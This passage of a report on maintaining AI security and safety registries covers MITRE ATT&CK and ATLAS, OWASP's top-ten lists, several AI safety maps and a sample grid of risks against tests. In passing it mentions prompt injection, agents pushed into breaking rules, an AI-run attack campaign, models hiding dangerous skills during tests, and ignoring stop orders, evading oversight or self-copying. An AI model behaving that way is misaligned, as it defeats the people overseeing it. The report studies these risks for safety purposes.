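The perfect match rate is not very impressive, because Guru and colleagues searched the summaries for techniques of the kind ATT&CK lists and so were unlikely to record anything of a different kind. They also left out accounts with too little detail to map. A stricter test would have analysts describe each activity in their own words first, then count the descriptions with no match in ATT&CK. A gap registry has the same problem if it makes every submitter choose from a fixed list of categories. It should at least offer an "other" option and have someone read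 those entries.

The case for new categories rests largely on GTG-1002. A reasonable argument against them is that MITRE's approach, as D3 describes it, is to record the behaviour and not the tool. Scanning a network is the same technique whether a person or an AI agent does it, and defenders may be able to detect it in the same way. The counterargument is that an agent can work much faster and on many more targets at once, so defenders have to react sooner.

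MITRE could also record this without a new technique. Version 19, released before the study, already lists GTG-1002 as a campaign, and MITRE has a separate format, Attack Flow, for describing how techniques follow one another. Version 20 added more techniques involving AI but kept the same 15 Enterprise tactics.

The study also shows how reorganising a registry affects research. Guru and colleagues found that 84.4% of the accounts had engaged in "Defense Evasion" and about 55% had used technique T1562. MITRE had retired both categories five weeks before the study came out on 3 June 2026. Anyone who repeats the study with the current version of ATT&CK will have to convert the old figures before comparing them.

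### How much influence companies have

Companies supply much of what MITRE records, so their interests could affect which attacks get entries. A vendor benefits when a respected registry lists the attacks its product detects, even if all the attacks are real. MITRE credits Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, with helping to develop the agent techniques that MITRE added to ATLAS in September 2025. Akto, another security vendor, says Zenity contributed 14 techniques and sub-techniques from its own list of attacks, about an eighth of the ATLAS total at the time.

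The 16 companies in the Secure AI project are mostly banks, security firms and large technology suppliers. They see attacks on the chatbots and agents that they or their customers use, but they are less likely to see attacks on schools, small charities or people using AI at home, or to pay someone to write those attacks up. This can happen without bad faith, and there is no evidence that a member has kept an attack out of ATLAS.

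MITRE's main safeguard is that its own staff make the decisions. In February 2026 it set up an advisory council for ATT&CK. Eight of the twelve members come from companies such as Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike, and the others come from MITRE, CISA and Purdue University. The council "does not have governing authority over ATT&CK", according to MITRE's announcement.

ATT&CK's requirement for evidence also helps, as do the public credits, which often name a contributor's employer. If a vendor exaggerated an attack, others could check the sources. ATLAS's grades also show when an attack has worked only in research. But these safeguards work much better against false entries than against missing ones. To find the missing ones, MITRE would have to seek reports from people who don't normally submit any.

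AI companies have a further advantage because only they can see most of what people do with their models. The public record of GTG-1002 depends heavily on what Anthropic has disclosed, and outsiders cannot inspect the 832 banned accounts. If another AI company investigated or published less, attacks using its models would be less likely to reach either registry, which could make its models look safer.

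## OWASP's top-ten lists: attack classes kept by volunteers

When a company offers MITRE a new attack technique, MITRE's paid staff decide whether to accept it. At the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), volunteers make such decisions, and many of them work for companies that sell security products. OWASP says it began in 2001, became a nonprofit in 2004 and had more than 275 active projects in 2024. The best known is the Top 10, a ranked list of the most serious security risks in web applications (programs people use through a browser, such as online banking).

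### How volunteers revise the Top 10

OWASP has published editions of its top-ten list in 2003, 2004, 2007, 2010, 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025. The early editions were based on little evidence. According to notes from a 2017 meeting (OWASP, 2017), the 2004 edition used no data and the 2007 edition used only CVE records.

The latest edition, OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), draws on tests of more than 2.8 million applications. Twelve named organisations and several anonymous ones reported how many applications they had tested each year since 2021, and how many had at least one instance of each type of weakness. An application with 4,000 instances counted the same as one with four, because automated tools list every repeat while human testers tend to list a weakness once.

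The volunteers then spent months sorting types of weakness listed in CWE, MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, into categories of up to 40 types each. To estimate how easy each type is to exploit and how much damage it does, they averaged severity scores from about 175,000 records in the National Vulnerability Database. NIST stopped adding details to many new records in the database in April 2026, so the next edition may have less complete data.

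The data fill only eight of the ten places. A survey of practitioners fills the other two, because reliable tests for a new kind of weakness can take years to develop and the data can't include what nobody tests for. In 2025, respondents strongly supported "software supply chain failures", such as an attacker tampering with a code library that many programs use. The category came third on the list, with the fewest occurrences in the data but the highest average severity scores. The survey had only 221 respondents, according to longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*, compared with more than 500 in 2017.

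The *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) describes how MITRE calculates its ranking of weaknesses from 39,080 CVE records rather than a survey. The calculation is easier to repeat every year than a survey, but a weakness that seldom gets a CVE record will rank low however dangerous it is.

Each OWASP identifier includes the year, as in A07:2025, so the next edition can put a different category seventh without changing what the old identifier means. MITRE's TA0005 has no year, so its meaning changed when MITRE gave the number to a new category.

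### The 2017 dispute

The volunteers publish a draft of each edition for comment before making it final. The April 2017 draft added an item, A7, "Insufficient Attack Protection", which called for applications to detect, respond to and block attacks. Jeff Williams, one of the list's two leaders, was also the founder and chief technology officer of Contrast Security, a company that sells software for doing this from inside a running application. Contrast had been a corporate sponsor of OWASP since January 2015 (OWASP, 2015).

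The blogger juerkkil (2017) wrote in *OWASP Top10 2017 draft released* that Contrast had lobbied A7 onto the list. In *OWASP Top 10 2017*, Johansson (2018) summarised the critics' view of A7 and another new item, A10 on underprotected APIs, as "failure to buy a tool". Others objected to the quality of the data, or to mixing flaws with missing defences in one list.

Williams replied in *Adding "A7: Insufficient Attack Protection" to the OWASP Top 10* (2017) that anyone could contribute to the list but very few people did. Williams added that more than 20 companies sold similar products, that free tools existed, and that Contrast gained far more from older items on the list. Williams also recalled similar accusations in 2013, when the list added the use of code libraries with known flaws. That item proved a good choice, since one analysis mentioned in the 2017 meeting notes linked such libraries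 to 24% of data breaches.

People without Williams's stake also disagreed about A7. In *OWASP Top 10 A7 Thoughts*, raesene (2017) liked the idea and pointed out that almost every application already locks an account after too many wrong passwords. But Waratek, which sold the same kind of product as Contrast and could have profited from A7, asked OWASP to remove it, arguing that the lack of a product is not a vulnerability. The employee who oversaw OWASP's projects wrote in OWASP (2017) that they had seen no violation of OWASP's rules.

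None of this proves that Williams added A7 to help Contrast. The bigger problem was that someone who could profit from an item helped choose it, and readers had no clear way to check the choice. According to CyberScoop's *OWASP postpones publication of Top 10 app vulnerabilities draft* (2017), the two leaders handed over to a new team at a meeting in June. The new team, led by long-time volunteer Andrew van der Stock, replaced both disputed items.

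The volunteers also changed the list's rules and methods:

- The Top 10 must always have at least two unrelated leaders.
- Data decide most of the places, and a survey decides up to two.
- The data and the discussion of each change are public.
- Developers must be able to fix every listed problem without paying for tools.

One of the replacements, "insufficient logging and monitoring", is also a missing defence. OWASP (2017) defended its inclusion by saying that survey respondents had chosen it and that organisations often take more than half a year to detect a breach. The reform therefore did not settle the argument over missing defences, but people could now see how an item got onto the list.

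Conflicts of interest also remained. Van der Stock worked for Synopsys, which supplied data for the new edition, and Contrast was still supplying data in 2025. Autodesk, which makes design software, sponsored the 2017 edition. A sponsor that mainly uses security tools has less reason to favour one than a sponsor that sells them.

The dispute delayed the final list from the summer to November. A registry of AI safety gaps could avoid a similar delay by adopting the rule about leaders before anyone complains.

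### The 2023 open letter

The dispute had been about influence over one list, but in February 2023 many of OWASP's project leaders made a broader complaint in an open letter, saying that OWASP needed to support its projects more. Security Boulevard's *Is a Project Exodus From OWASP Looming?* (2023) lists their five requests, including a plan to fund key projects such as the Top 10, governance independent of vendors, and better shared infrastructure.

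The whole core team of ZAP, a free tool for finding flaws in web applications, signed the letter. ZAP (2023) said that hundreds of thousands of companies and individuals used the tool, but most of its small team worked on it in their own time. Some competitors had hundreds of people working on their products. Eghbal found the same pattern in other open-source software.

Two members of OWASP's board had also signed the letter, and they were invited to lead a discussion of practical ways to meet its requests (agenda in OWASP's *February 2023 Public Board / Leaders' Meeting*, 2023). One was Mark Curphey, OWASP's founder, who had complained in 2022 that members had no way to vote for radical change (Security Boulevard's *OWASP at a Crossroads*, 2022). At a board meeting the next month, Curphey asked each member what would have to change before OWASP could respond to the letter, and then resigned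 (minutes in OWASP's *March 2023 Videoconference*, 2023).

Not everyone agreed with the letter. FAUN.dev's *The (de)Evolution of OWASP* summarises an essay that warned against central management because OWASP's strength lay in finding new talent and letting local groups start things. The essay suggested that projects needing more support could work with other open-source foundations. That seems reasonable for software like ZAP, which needs constant work. A list that changes every few years takes much less effort to maintain, but someone still has to be willing to produce the next edition.

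OWASP has since provided some of the infrastructure. Staff slides from OWASP (2025) mention more accounts for sharing software and an effort to get free cloud computing for projects. When staff asked project leaders about funding and other matters in a messaging channel, they got two replies. Some leaders may have missed the message, but the result suggests that volunteers who want better governance may not have time to take part in it.

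### Four AI projects

OWASP has three top-ten lists for AI and a longer guide, the AI Exchange.

| Project | First release | Latest revision | Leaders | Sponsors | Active in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | 2023 | August 2026 | Steve Wilson, Rock Lambros | Security companies, including F5 and WitnessAI | Yes |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | December 2025 | First edition | John Sotiropoulos, Keren Katz | Same as above | Yes |
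| Machine Learning Security Top 10 | 2023, as a draft | Still a draft | Shain Singh, Sagar Bhure, Ben Kereopa-Yorke | None named | Apparently not |
| AI Exchange | 2022, under another name | Continuous | Rob van der Veer, Aruneesh Salhotra, Behnaz Karimi | Straiker, Casco, AI Security Academy | Yes |

The first list covers applications built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The agentic list covers AI that acts through tools and remembers earlier sessions. It developed from one item on the LLM list, "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs. Both lists belong to OWASP's GenAI Security Project, which started a sponsorship programme in November 2024 and was still publishing guidance in late November 2026.

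The Machine Learning Security Top 10 also covers older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. In July 2026, OWASP's website still described the list as a draft that "is being modified frequently". But a copy of OWASP's wiki shows that the front page of the project's wiki had last changed in August 2023. An earlier attempt, the Top 5 Machine Learning Risks, was supposed to have a new release every year, but the newest item in OWASP's news log for it is from June 2018.

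Neither page mentions that work has stopped, which was also a problem with the abandoned living reviews. In 2025 OWASP's staff began archiving project repositories that nobody had updated since 2023 or earlier. Archiving is an easy way to warn users, because an archived repository stays readable but carries a notice that nobody is working on it.

OWASP's *AI Exchange* has no fixed number of entries. Volunteers keep revising its 383 pages of guidance on threats and defences, and the material feeds into an international standard on AI security and a draft standard for the EU's AI Act. OWASP's page for potential sponsors still gives the length as "over 200 pages", so even this active project has trouble keeping all its pages consistent.

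OWASP credits 83 people from 25 countries with shaping the Exchange. At least 17 of them helped review the AI Act standard in summer 2026, which suggests that a defined task with an outside deadline attracts volunteers. Contributors may not promote commercial products, and must disclose any connection to a tool they cite and any substantial use of AI. One person has done much of the coordination. In *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, a message to OWASP's board, van der Veer (2024) asked not to be given another standards project on top of running the Exchange and coordinating 50 experts.

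### Prompt injection in three editions

Prompt injection has ranked first in all three editions of the LLM list. The 2026 edition expands the description to include instructions hidden in images, audio or video, and instructions that stay in an agent's memory after the session ends.

For that edition, the volunteers compared their vote with recorded incidents for the first time. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the new list by the security company Invicti, they collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

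Prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten based on incidents alone. OWASP explains that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach incident databases (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026).

This could be true, but a low count doesn't prove it. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in particular products, and prompt injection affects almost any product in which a model reads untrusted text, so people may not report each case. Practitioners may also overrate a famous attack. In the competition that Vassilev cites, persistent attackers got nearly every AI agent to break its rules. That result is a better reason to keep prompt injection near the top, though it also suggests that the defences don't work very well.

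The ranking may depend on judgement as much as on the formula. If the volunteers had taken a weighted average of ranks, prompt injection would have scored at least 3.5 (three-quarters of 1 plus a quarter of 11). Sensitive information disclosure, which Invicti says ranked similarly in the vote and the incident data, would have scored about 2 and taken first place. The formula may use something other than ranks, and publishing the calculation alongside the list would let readers check.

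Comparing the votes with the incident record also revealed a probable blind spot. Voters ranked misinformation, meaning false output that a person or another program acts on, near the bottom, but it was near the top of the incident record. It rose from ninth place to seventh. A gap registry could likewise compare the gaps that researchers consider most important with the failures that people report.

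Three first places in a row show that practitioners still worry about prompt injection, but not whether anyone is closer to solving it.

### What a limit of ten gains and loses

People read short lists. OWASP (2026) reports that its 2026 LLM list was downloaded more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours. Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security told CyberScoop that anyone can list every possible vulnerability, but such lists mostly confuse people. Agreeing on the ten that matter most is harder.

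With only ten categories, the 2025 web list covers 248 of the 968 types of weakness in MITRE's catalogue, or about a quarter, and it covers that many only because the categories are very broad. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) criticizes the categories for becoming less concrete over the years, with half of them now containing more than 30 types each. For example, a developer who reads "security misconfiguration" still has to find out what to change.

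An item can also lose its place when the problem hasn't been fixed. In 2017 the volunteers dropped cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send unwanted commands to another site. They had added it in 2007, when almost every application was vulnerable. By 2017 only about 5% were, mainly because common programming tools included a defence. The volunteers also dropped unvalidated redirects, which attackers can use to send people from a trusted site to a malicious one. OWASP (2017) reported that about 8% of applications still had that flaw, but another item outranked it.

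New problems may also be left off the list until a place opens. Brian Glas, one of the Top 10's leaders, told SecurityBrief that the tenth item in 2025, which covers how programs handle errors and other abnormal conditions, had been just outside the list for several years. That year the volunteers partly got around the limit by adding a few extra items after the ten, including one on trusting AI-written code too readily.

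A registry of AI safety gaps can avoid most of these losses by keeping every entry and publishing a ranked selection once a year. Readers would get a short list, and an entry that dropped off it would keep its number, status and date of last check.

### Why some lists stay active

The LLM list was already successful before its sponsorship programme began, so money doesn't explain the difference between the active AI projects and the stalled ones. Sponsors probably came because the list was popular, and then helped it to grow. The number of leaders doesn't explain the difference either, since the Machine Learning Security Top 10 had three leaders and a core team.

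Commercial interest is a more likely cause. Since 2023, companies have rushed to build products on language models and then on agents, and others have rushed to sell protection for them. Wilson is an executive at the security company Exabeam, and Katz works for another, Tenable. Their volunteer work also benefits their employers, which largely removes the free rider problem. There was much less new business in protecting image classifiers. This is a guess, since there are so few projects to compare, and tired leaders or bad luck could also explain a stalled list.

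Commercial interests are a concern again, as they were in 2017. The GenAI project now publishes a directory of security products alongside its lists, although the 2017 reform of the web Top 10 was meant to keep that list's advice free of paid tools. Nobody has shown that a sponsor bought a place on an AI list, and the incident data make buying one somewhat harder.

Some entries in a gap registry, such as prompt injection, would interest vendors. Many others, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding a dangerous skill during a test, give vendors little to sell yet. If volunteers maintained the registry as OWASP's do, they would probably keep the entries that interest vendors up to date while the others became outdated.

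## Which maps of AI safety research are still kept up

OWASP's volunteers mostly maintain the lists that interest vendors. AI safety researchers have mapped their own field, including problems that nobody can sell a product for yet. Several have promised to keep their maps up to date. The table shows the status of eight maps, reviews and databases on 5 December 2026.

The maps include Longterm Wiki, an online encyclopedia of AI risk, and a map of safety tools for open AI models that François, Péran and colleagues published in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025). Two others, the AI Incident Database and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), collect cases in which AI systems have failed or caused harm. A map is "current" if no update is overdue, judging by what its maintainers promised or how often they have updated it, and "slowing" if one is overdue. It is "finished" if nobody promised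 further updates.

| Map | What it records | Maintainer | Sponsor | Promised schedule | Latest update found | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Risks named in published frameworks | MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland | Coefficient Giving | Review twice a year | December 2025 | Slowing |
| Shallow review of technical AI safety | Research agendas and who works on them | Arb Research | Coefficient Giving | None, but yearly so far | 2025 edition | Current |
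| AISafety.com map | Organisations, programmes and projects | AISafety.com | Not found | "Up-to-date", with no interval | Version 2 | Unclear |
| Singapore Consensus | Research priorities | A secretariat led by a Singaporean government agency | Singapore, as host | None found, but yearly so far | July 2026 | Current |
| Columbia Convening map | Safety tools for open models, and missing ones | Workshop participants | Mozilla and Columbia University | None | April 2025 | Finished |
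| AI Incident Database | Reported harms from AI | Responsible AI Collaborative | Not found | Not found | Not found | Unclear |
| Agent Incident Registry | Publicly reported failures of AI agents | Its authors | Not found | Weekly review | September 2026 | Current |
| Longterm Wiki | Topics, organisations and events in AI risk | Apparently QURI, a small research group | QURI's donors | Set for each page, from weekly to six-weekly | 2026 | In doubt |

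None of the eight maps appears to list individual unsolved problems with a status for each, so even if all of them were current, a funder could not use them to check whether the invented gap EG-112 was still open. Levine's MAIS repository comes closer, but it covers only mathematical problems.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks named in existing papers, reports and policies. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) explain how they built it in *The AI Risk Repository*. In April 2024 they searched academic databases and preprint servers, then followed up citations and asked experts to suggest missing documents. Of the 17,288 documents they found, 43 met their criteria. They copied each risk in its original wording and sorted it by cause and by type of harm. After three rounds of additions, the repository has 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

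Each entry records that a document names a particular risk. Like a CVE record, the entry stays true, so the team rarely has to recheck old ones. The repository can still become outdated if the team misses new documents.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) describes a plan to publish an update in every quarter of 2025, but the team published only two that year. The second, announced on 4 December in the initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), came eight months after the first, while earlier versions were four months apart. Slattery and colleagues now describe a review twice a year, but a year after version 4 there is no sign of version 5. The initiative's index of resources lists version 4 as the latest, although it also lists other work from April 2026.

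The team may still be reviewing suggestions. A review that found nothing worth adding might not lead to a new version, though this would be surprising in such a busy field. If the team published the date of every review, users could tell whether a half-year without a new version meant that the review found nothing to add or that it was skipped.

The reviews have also become less productive. Between May 2024 and March 2025, people suggested 44 documents and the team added 22. Between March and December 2025, people suggested 78 and the team added nine. Suggestions came in about twice as fast, but the team screened almost nine documents for each one it added, up from two. Slattery and colleagues rightly cite the earlier figures as evidence of active maintenance, but the two sets together suggest that each addition now takes more work. The figures do not show why. Perhaps the repository already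 had most of the good frameworks, or more people were suggesting their own work.

Five authors extracted risks for the paper and three sorted them, but for each update since version 2, one person has done both and brought unclear cases to the team. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having two people do this independently would reduce errors. Unusually, the team publishes a list of every document it has rejected as well as those it has included.

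The team does not seem to have repeated its April 2024 search, so it adds newer documents mainly when someone suggests them. This can take a while. Only four of the nine documents added in version 4 dated from 2025, and one was a UK government paper from 2023. Another, from 2024, lists 18 challenges in making language models safe and more than 200 research questions. The repository can record the risks in that paper, but it has no field for whether anyone has since answered the questions.

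The team has also had trouble keeping its own website consistent. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* gives the correct total of 74 frameworks, but its *About Us* page and the bottom of its version 4 announcement still give 65, even though version 4 added the other nine.

Meanwhile, the team updated its map of AI laws and policies in April 2026, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* presents a new tool that shows risks, real incidents and governance documents side by side. The team may be responding to the incentive to start projects instead of maintaining them, but it could also reasonably have decided that connecting its existing risks to real incidents would help users more than adding a 75th framework. A lack of user interest is unlikely to be the reason, since the website has had more than 370,000 users.

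Slattery and colleagues promise to state clearly on the website whether the repository "remains actively updated or has become a static archive". Most maintainers, including those of the lapsed living reviews, offer less. But the promise doesn't cover registries whose updates are slowing down, and a team can easily put off declaring that it has stopped. The main page still describes the repository as regularly updated. Users would learn more from a date of last review, and nobody would have to decide when a slowing repository had become static.

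### The Shallow review of technical AI safety

Arb Research review the whole field once a year rather than adding to a database as suggestions come in. For the 2025 edition, their third, they processed every arXiv paper on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), every post on a specialist forum and a year's worth of Twitter. They call the review shallow because they are not specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry, up from about one the year before.

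Each entry covers a research agenda, a line of work that one or more groups are pursuing. The entry on unlearning, a set of methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, explains how this could make AI safer and lists 18 papers and posts, a critique and several funders. It also includes an estimate that 10 to 50 people work on unlearning full time. Estimates like this partly provide the database of headcounts that Rhodes-Brandon proposed.

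A list of research agendas is easier to keep up to date than a list of unsolved problems. In the 2024 edition, Arb Research moved every agenda with no public output that year to a separate list, and put those they knew to be inactive in a "graveyard". A maintainer can apply such a rule quickly, without judging whether the research succeeded. But a problem may still be unsolved after everyone has stopped working on it, so a gap registry would need separate fields for whether anyone is working on a problem and whether it is solved.

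Readers of the 2024 edition questioned or corrected several entries. One noticed that the spreadsheet listed the same organisation twice, under its full name and its abbreviation. The head of a small research group corrected the group's listed name, headcount and assumptions about how hard alignment is. Another reader asked why the review still listed a research programme at OpenAI whose team had broken up, and was told that similar work was continuing elsewhere in the company. They settled this in a few messages, but only because someone who knew about the team happened to read that entry.

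In the same comments, a reader asked for a "living document" and suggested putting the review on GitHub, where researchers could propose changes to their own entries and everyone could see the history. The 2025 edition partly does this. Its data and processing code are on GitHub, so another group could continue the review if Arb Research stopped. Arb Research still asks readers to report errors in comments and corrects them itself.

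Letting researchers maintain their own entries would save Arb Research time and bring in people who know the work well. But those researchers have a reason to make their work look active and promising, especially if funders read the review. People who have stopped working on an agenda may never update its entry. Someone independent would still need to look for inactive entries, as Arb Research does for the yearly edition.

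Like any survey, the review goes out of date between editions. The 2025 edition, for example, describes Anthropic as privately held, but the company went public on 19 November 2026. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared yet, but the 2025 edition came out late in the year, so a new one is not overdue.

### The AISafety.com map and its graveyard

The team behind the AISafety.com map has committed to keeping it accurate but has not promised to check it on a schedule. It relies partly on users, who can report changes through a form or in comments. The current version initially left out Tarbell by mistake, although the website's funders page listed it. The team added it to the map after a reader of the announcement asked whether the omission was deliberate. A single database behind both pages would have prevented the omission.

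This map also has a graveyard, where the team puts discontinued projects instead of deleting them. A reader who searches for a closed project can find out what happened to it, and someone planning a similar project can ask the former organisers why they stopped. If the team recorded when each project started and ended, the graveyard would also provide good data on how long AI safety projects last.

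Without a date of last check for each listing, readers can't tell which organisations are still active. An organisation that has run out of money is unlikely to submit a form to report it. The team would probably find more closures by writing to every listed organisation once a year and marking those that don't reply.

### Maps that come out of meetings

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out in July 2026, two months after its contributors met in Singapore. The writers started from the 2025 edition, the International AI Safety Report and other recent lists of priorities. They sent a draft to a 14-member steering committee and all attendees, then revised it several times.

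The new edition also makes changes easy to find. The chapter on risk assessment, for example, opens with developments since the previous edition and the research each one makes more urgent. A funder who read the 2025 edition can start with these notes.

The yearly meeting probably helps keep the document up to date by giving contributors a deadline, as the AI Act standard did for OWASP's volunteers. A government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, supplies most of the secretariat, so the work does not depend on researchers' spare time. However, two editions are too few to show a lasting habit, and the series could end if the government's priorities change.

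Because the writers look for points of broad agreement, they may leave out a gap that only a few specialists recognise or that a company would rather not discuss. Errors can also get past a large group of contributors. The document cites a paper on international cooperation over AI safety three times with the date 2005, almost certainly a misprint for 2025.

On 19 November 2024, after six weeks of preparation by a smaller group, more than 45 experts met in San Francisco for the Columbia Convening to work out which safety tools existed for open AI models and which were missing. In their report, François and colleagues list gaps such as the shortage of safety tests in many languages and weak defences against prompt injection in AI agents. They wanted to influence a summit in France in February 2025, and revised the report again that April.

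François and colleagues did not promise to keep the map current, so calling it a failure would be unfair. But a developer who finds it today may not realise that its list of available tools is 20 months old. A note at the top that they plan no more updates would help.

### Records of incidents

*The Agent Incident Registry* uses many of the practices that suit a gap registry. Every week its maintainers look for new cases, make corrections and check whether the sources are still online. They never reuse an identifier. When they merge two records, the old identifier becomes an alias for the new one, so a citation to either still works. They hold back any case until they can reach a supporting source.

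They also froze a copy of the data on 5 September 2026 for their own analysis and number later updates separately. Anyone can repeat the analysis on the same records, even if the live registry has since changed.

The registry's good start is weak evidence of how long it will last, because a weekly schedule is much easier to keep for three months than for three years. Upkeep is easier, however, because old incident reports, like CVE records, rarely need rechecking. The maintainers suggest using the registry to check whether existing tests cover the failures that actually happen, but warn against using it to estimate how common those failures are, since it contains only publicly disclosed cases.

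The AI Incident Database covers AI systems of all kinds. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the Responsible AI Collaborative runs the database, and an MIT researcher leads a separate tracker that classifies reported incidents by cause, type of harm and severity. If the database stopped taking reports, the tracker would have little new to classify, even if its own staff and funding were secure.

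### Longterm Wiki and the end of QURI's research

The maintainers of Longterm Wiki gave each page its own update schedule. A dashboard shows how long ago someone last updated each page, how overdue it is and how urgently it needs attention. Three of its rows show how this works. The importance column is an interpretation of a score that seems to run from 0 to 100.

| Page | Time between updates | Last updated | Importance | Priority |
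|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 7 days | 9 days ago | 85 | 1.09 |
| Center for AI Safety | 21 days | 51 days ago | 42 | 1.02 |
| AI Safety Solution Cruxes | 45 days | 47 days ago | 82 | 0.86 |

The numbers fit a simple formula:

priority = (days since last update ÷ planned days between updates) × (importance ÷ 100)

For the OpenAI Foundation, this gives 9 ÷ 7 × 0.85, or 1.09. An important page moves up the list soon after its update is due. A less important page waits longer, but not forever, because its priority keeps rising. A gap registry could easily use the same formula. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the planned interval, and a poor choice could send the maintainer back every week to a page that rarely changes.

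Maintainers can use the formula to decide what to do next, but they still need time to do it. On the dashboard, the pages on the Center for AI Safety and AI-powered fraud were each 30 days overdue. Both pages come from a list of the most urgent ones, so they do not show what share of the wiki was late.

The wiki seems to have been a project of QURI, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which built forecasting and estimation tools. About seven years after starting QURI in 2019, its founder announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that it would do no new research or software development. QURI had been mainly one person for the previous year. The founder had felt held back by a small computing budget, had become more worried that advanced AI would arrive soon, and had accepted an AI safety job at Google DeepMind.

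QURI still has enough money to pay for servers, software upkeep and bookkeeping for at least four years. That will keep its main tools running, but a wiki also needs someone to read the news and rewrite pages. The founder's account of each project's future does not mention the wiki. If QURI treats the wiki like its other websites, it could stay online for years after anyone last checked a page, and readers might assume it is current.

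Two of QURI's other projects were websites that had not worked "for some time" when its founder announced that QURI would formally end them. Such delays are probably common when one person runs several projects, because closing one properly takes time and a broken website causes its owner no immediate trouble.

In the comments, a reader offered to take over QURI. The founder replied that there was little to take over, as it had no staff and not much intellectual property, and doubted that related work would benefit from being done inside QURI. A registry would be more useful to inherit, because a successor could use its entries, identifiers and change history. Its maintainer should therefore make sure someone else can edit the data and renew the web address.

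### Maintainers, money and scope

QURI is the clearest example here of a project that depended on one person. It lost its only full-time researcher while it still had money, which supports Eghbal's view that such projects depend more on people than on funds. The MIT repository has a larger team, but one person prepares each update, so it could have the same weakness. Still, one committed person can do very well, as Thomas Bloom has with the Erdős problems, although many users help.

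Grants create a different risk because much of the money comes from one funder. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, pays for the MIT repository and Arb Research's review, and was one of QURI's funders. If it lost interest in this kind of work, several maps could lose support in the same year. QURI's founder recalls that two funders interested in its area, the FTX Future Fund and a forecasting fund at Coefficient Giving, both closed fairly quickly. QURI usually raised money one year at a time, which must have made it hard to promise several years of upkeep.

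A narrow scope seems to help, but the evidence is mixed. The Agent Incident Registry covers one kind of event, and its maintainers can review it every week. Longterm Wiki covers companies, lawsuits, research and fraud, and its maintainers had trouble keeping to their own schedules. But Arb Research has covered a very broad field for three years in a row by spending little time on each entry and updating only once a year. A maintainer with limited hours has to give up some breadth, depth or frequency, and the projects in difficulty may be the ones that promised too much of all three.

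The Shallow review and the Singapore Consensus, the two maps that are more than a year old and still current, are published as whole editions. A new edition gives its makers something to announce, as a launch does, but readers have to wait up to a year for a correction. A registry could correct entries all year and also publish a numbered edition every December.

### Why eight maps cannot give a failure rate

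These eight maps were not chosen at random, and they are biased towards survivors, as lists of biological databases are. Even if the slowing repository and the doubtful wiki count as failures, the failure rate across all AI safety maps may not be a quarter. No map in the table is completely gone, which probably reflects how people find maps more than how well maps survive.

Even a random sample of eight maps would be too small to estimate the failure rate precisely. If two of the eight had failed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 65%, using a 95% confidence interval. The share also depends on how failure is defined. Counting the Columbia map as a failure because nobody updates it would raise the share to three in eight, while not counting the MIT repository because its team is still active would lower it to one in eight.

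Most of the eight also began in 2023 or later. Closures of palaeontology databases first peaked at the age of five, and few AI safety maps are that old, so many of those that look well maintained are too new to show whether they will last.

A better study would start with an old list and find out what became of everything on it, as Imker did with biology databases. The 2024 edition of the Shallow review ends with a list of other reviews and taxonomies, compiled before anyone knew which would last. Someone could record when each was last updated and ask the maintainers of the inactive ones why they stopped. That would probably take a few days, and repeating it every year would give AI safety its first real figures on how long these maps last.

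## Evaluation gaps: recording what has not been tested

None of the eight maps keeps a running record of which risks nobody can test for. To build one, a maintainer would make a grid with a row for each risk and a column for each existing test, mark which tests cover which risks, and look for risks with no test.

### A grid of risks and tests

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is a convenient source of rows. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that following the code is voluntary but gives a company a presumption of conformity with the matching parts of the EU's AI Act. Under the code, makers of the most powerful models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A maintainer who wants more rows could use the MIT AI Risk Repository.

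The grid below matches these four risks to four invented tests. The exam has multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology and chemistry. In the hacking exercises, a model tries to break into practice networks. The refusal test consists of plainly worded requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. The stop test measures whether a chatbot stops when told to during a short chat.

| Risk | Exam | Hacking exercises | Refusal test | Stop test |
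|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Cyber offence | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Harmful manipulation | – | – | – | – |
| Loss of control | – | – | – | Yes |

The empty row for manipulation is an obvious gap. Four of the five filled cells have less obvious problems. If the five best models all score 97% or 98% on the exam, it can no longer show whether a new model knows more than the last one. The refusal test uses only plain requests and omits the disguised ones that attackers use. The stop test leaves out agents that are hours into a long task. EG-112 records this gap, but a "yes" in the grid would hide it.

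Each cell therefore needs to record what the test measures, what it leaves out, and when someone last checked that it still distinguishes between the best models.

The number of empty cells is a poor measure of progress because it depends on how finely the maintainer divides the risks. Splitting "loss of control" into ignoring stop orders, evading oversight and self-copying would turn one covered row into one covered row and two empty ones, even though the tests had not changed. A grid also can't show a risk that nobody has thought of.

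### Bench-2-CoP: 194,955 questions

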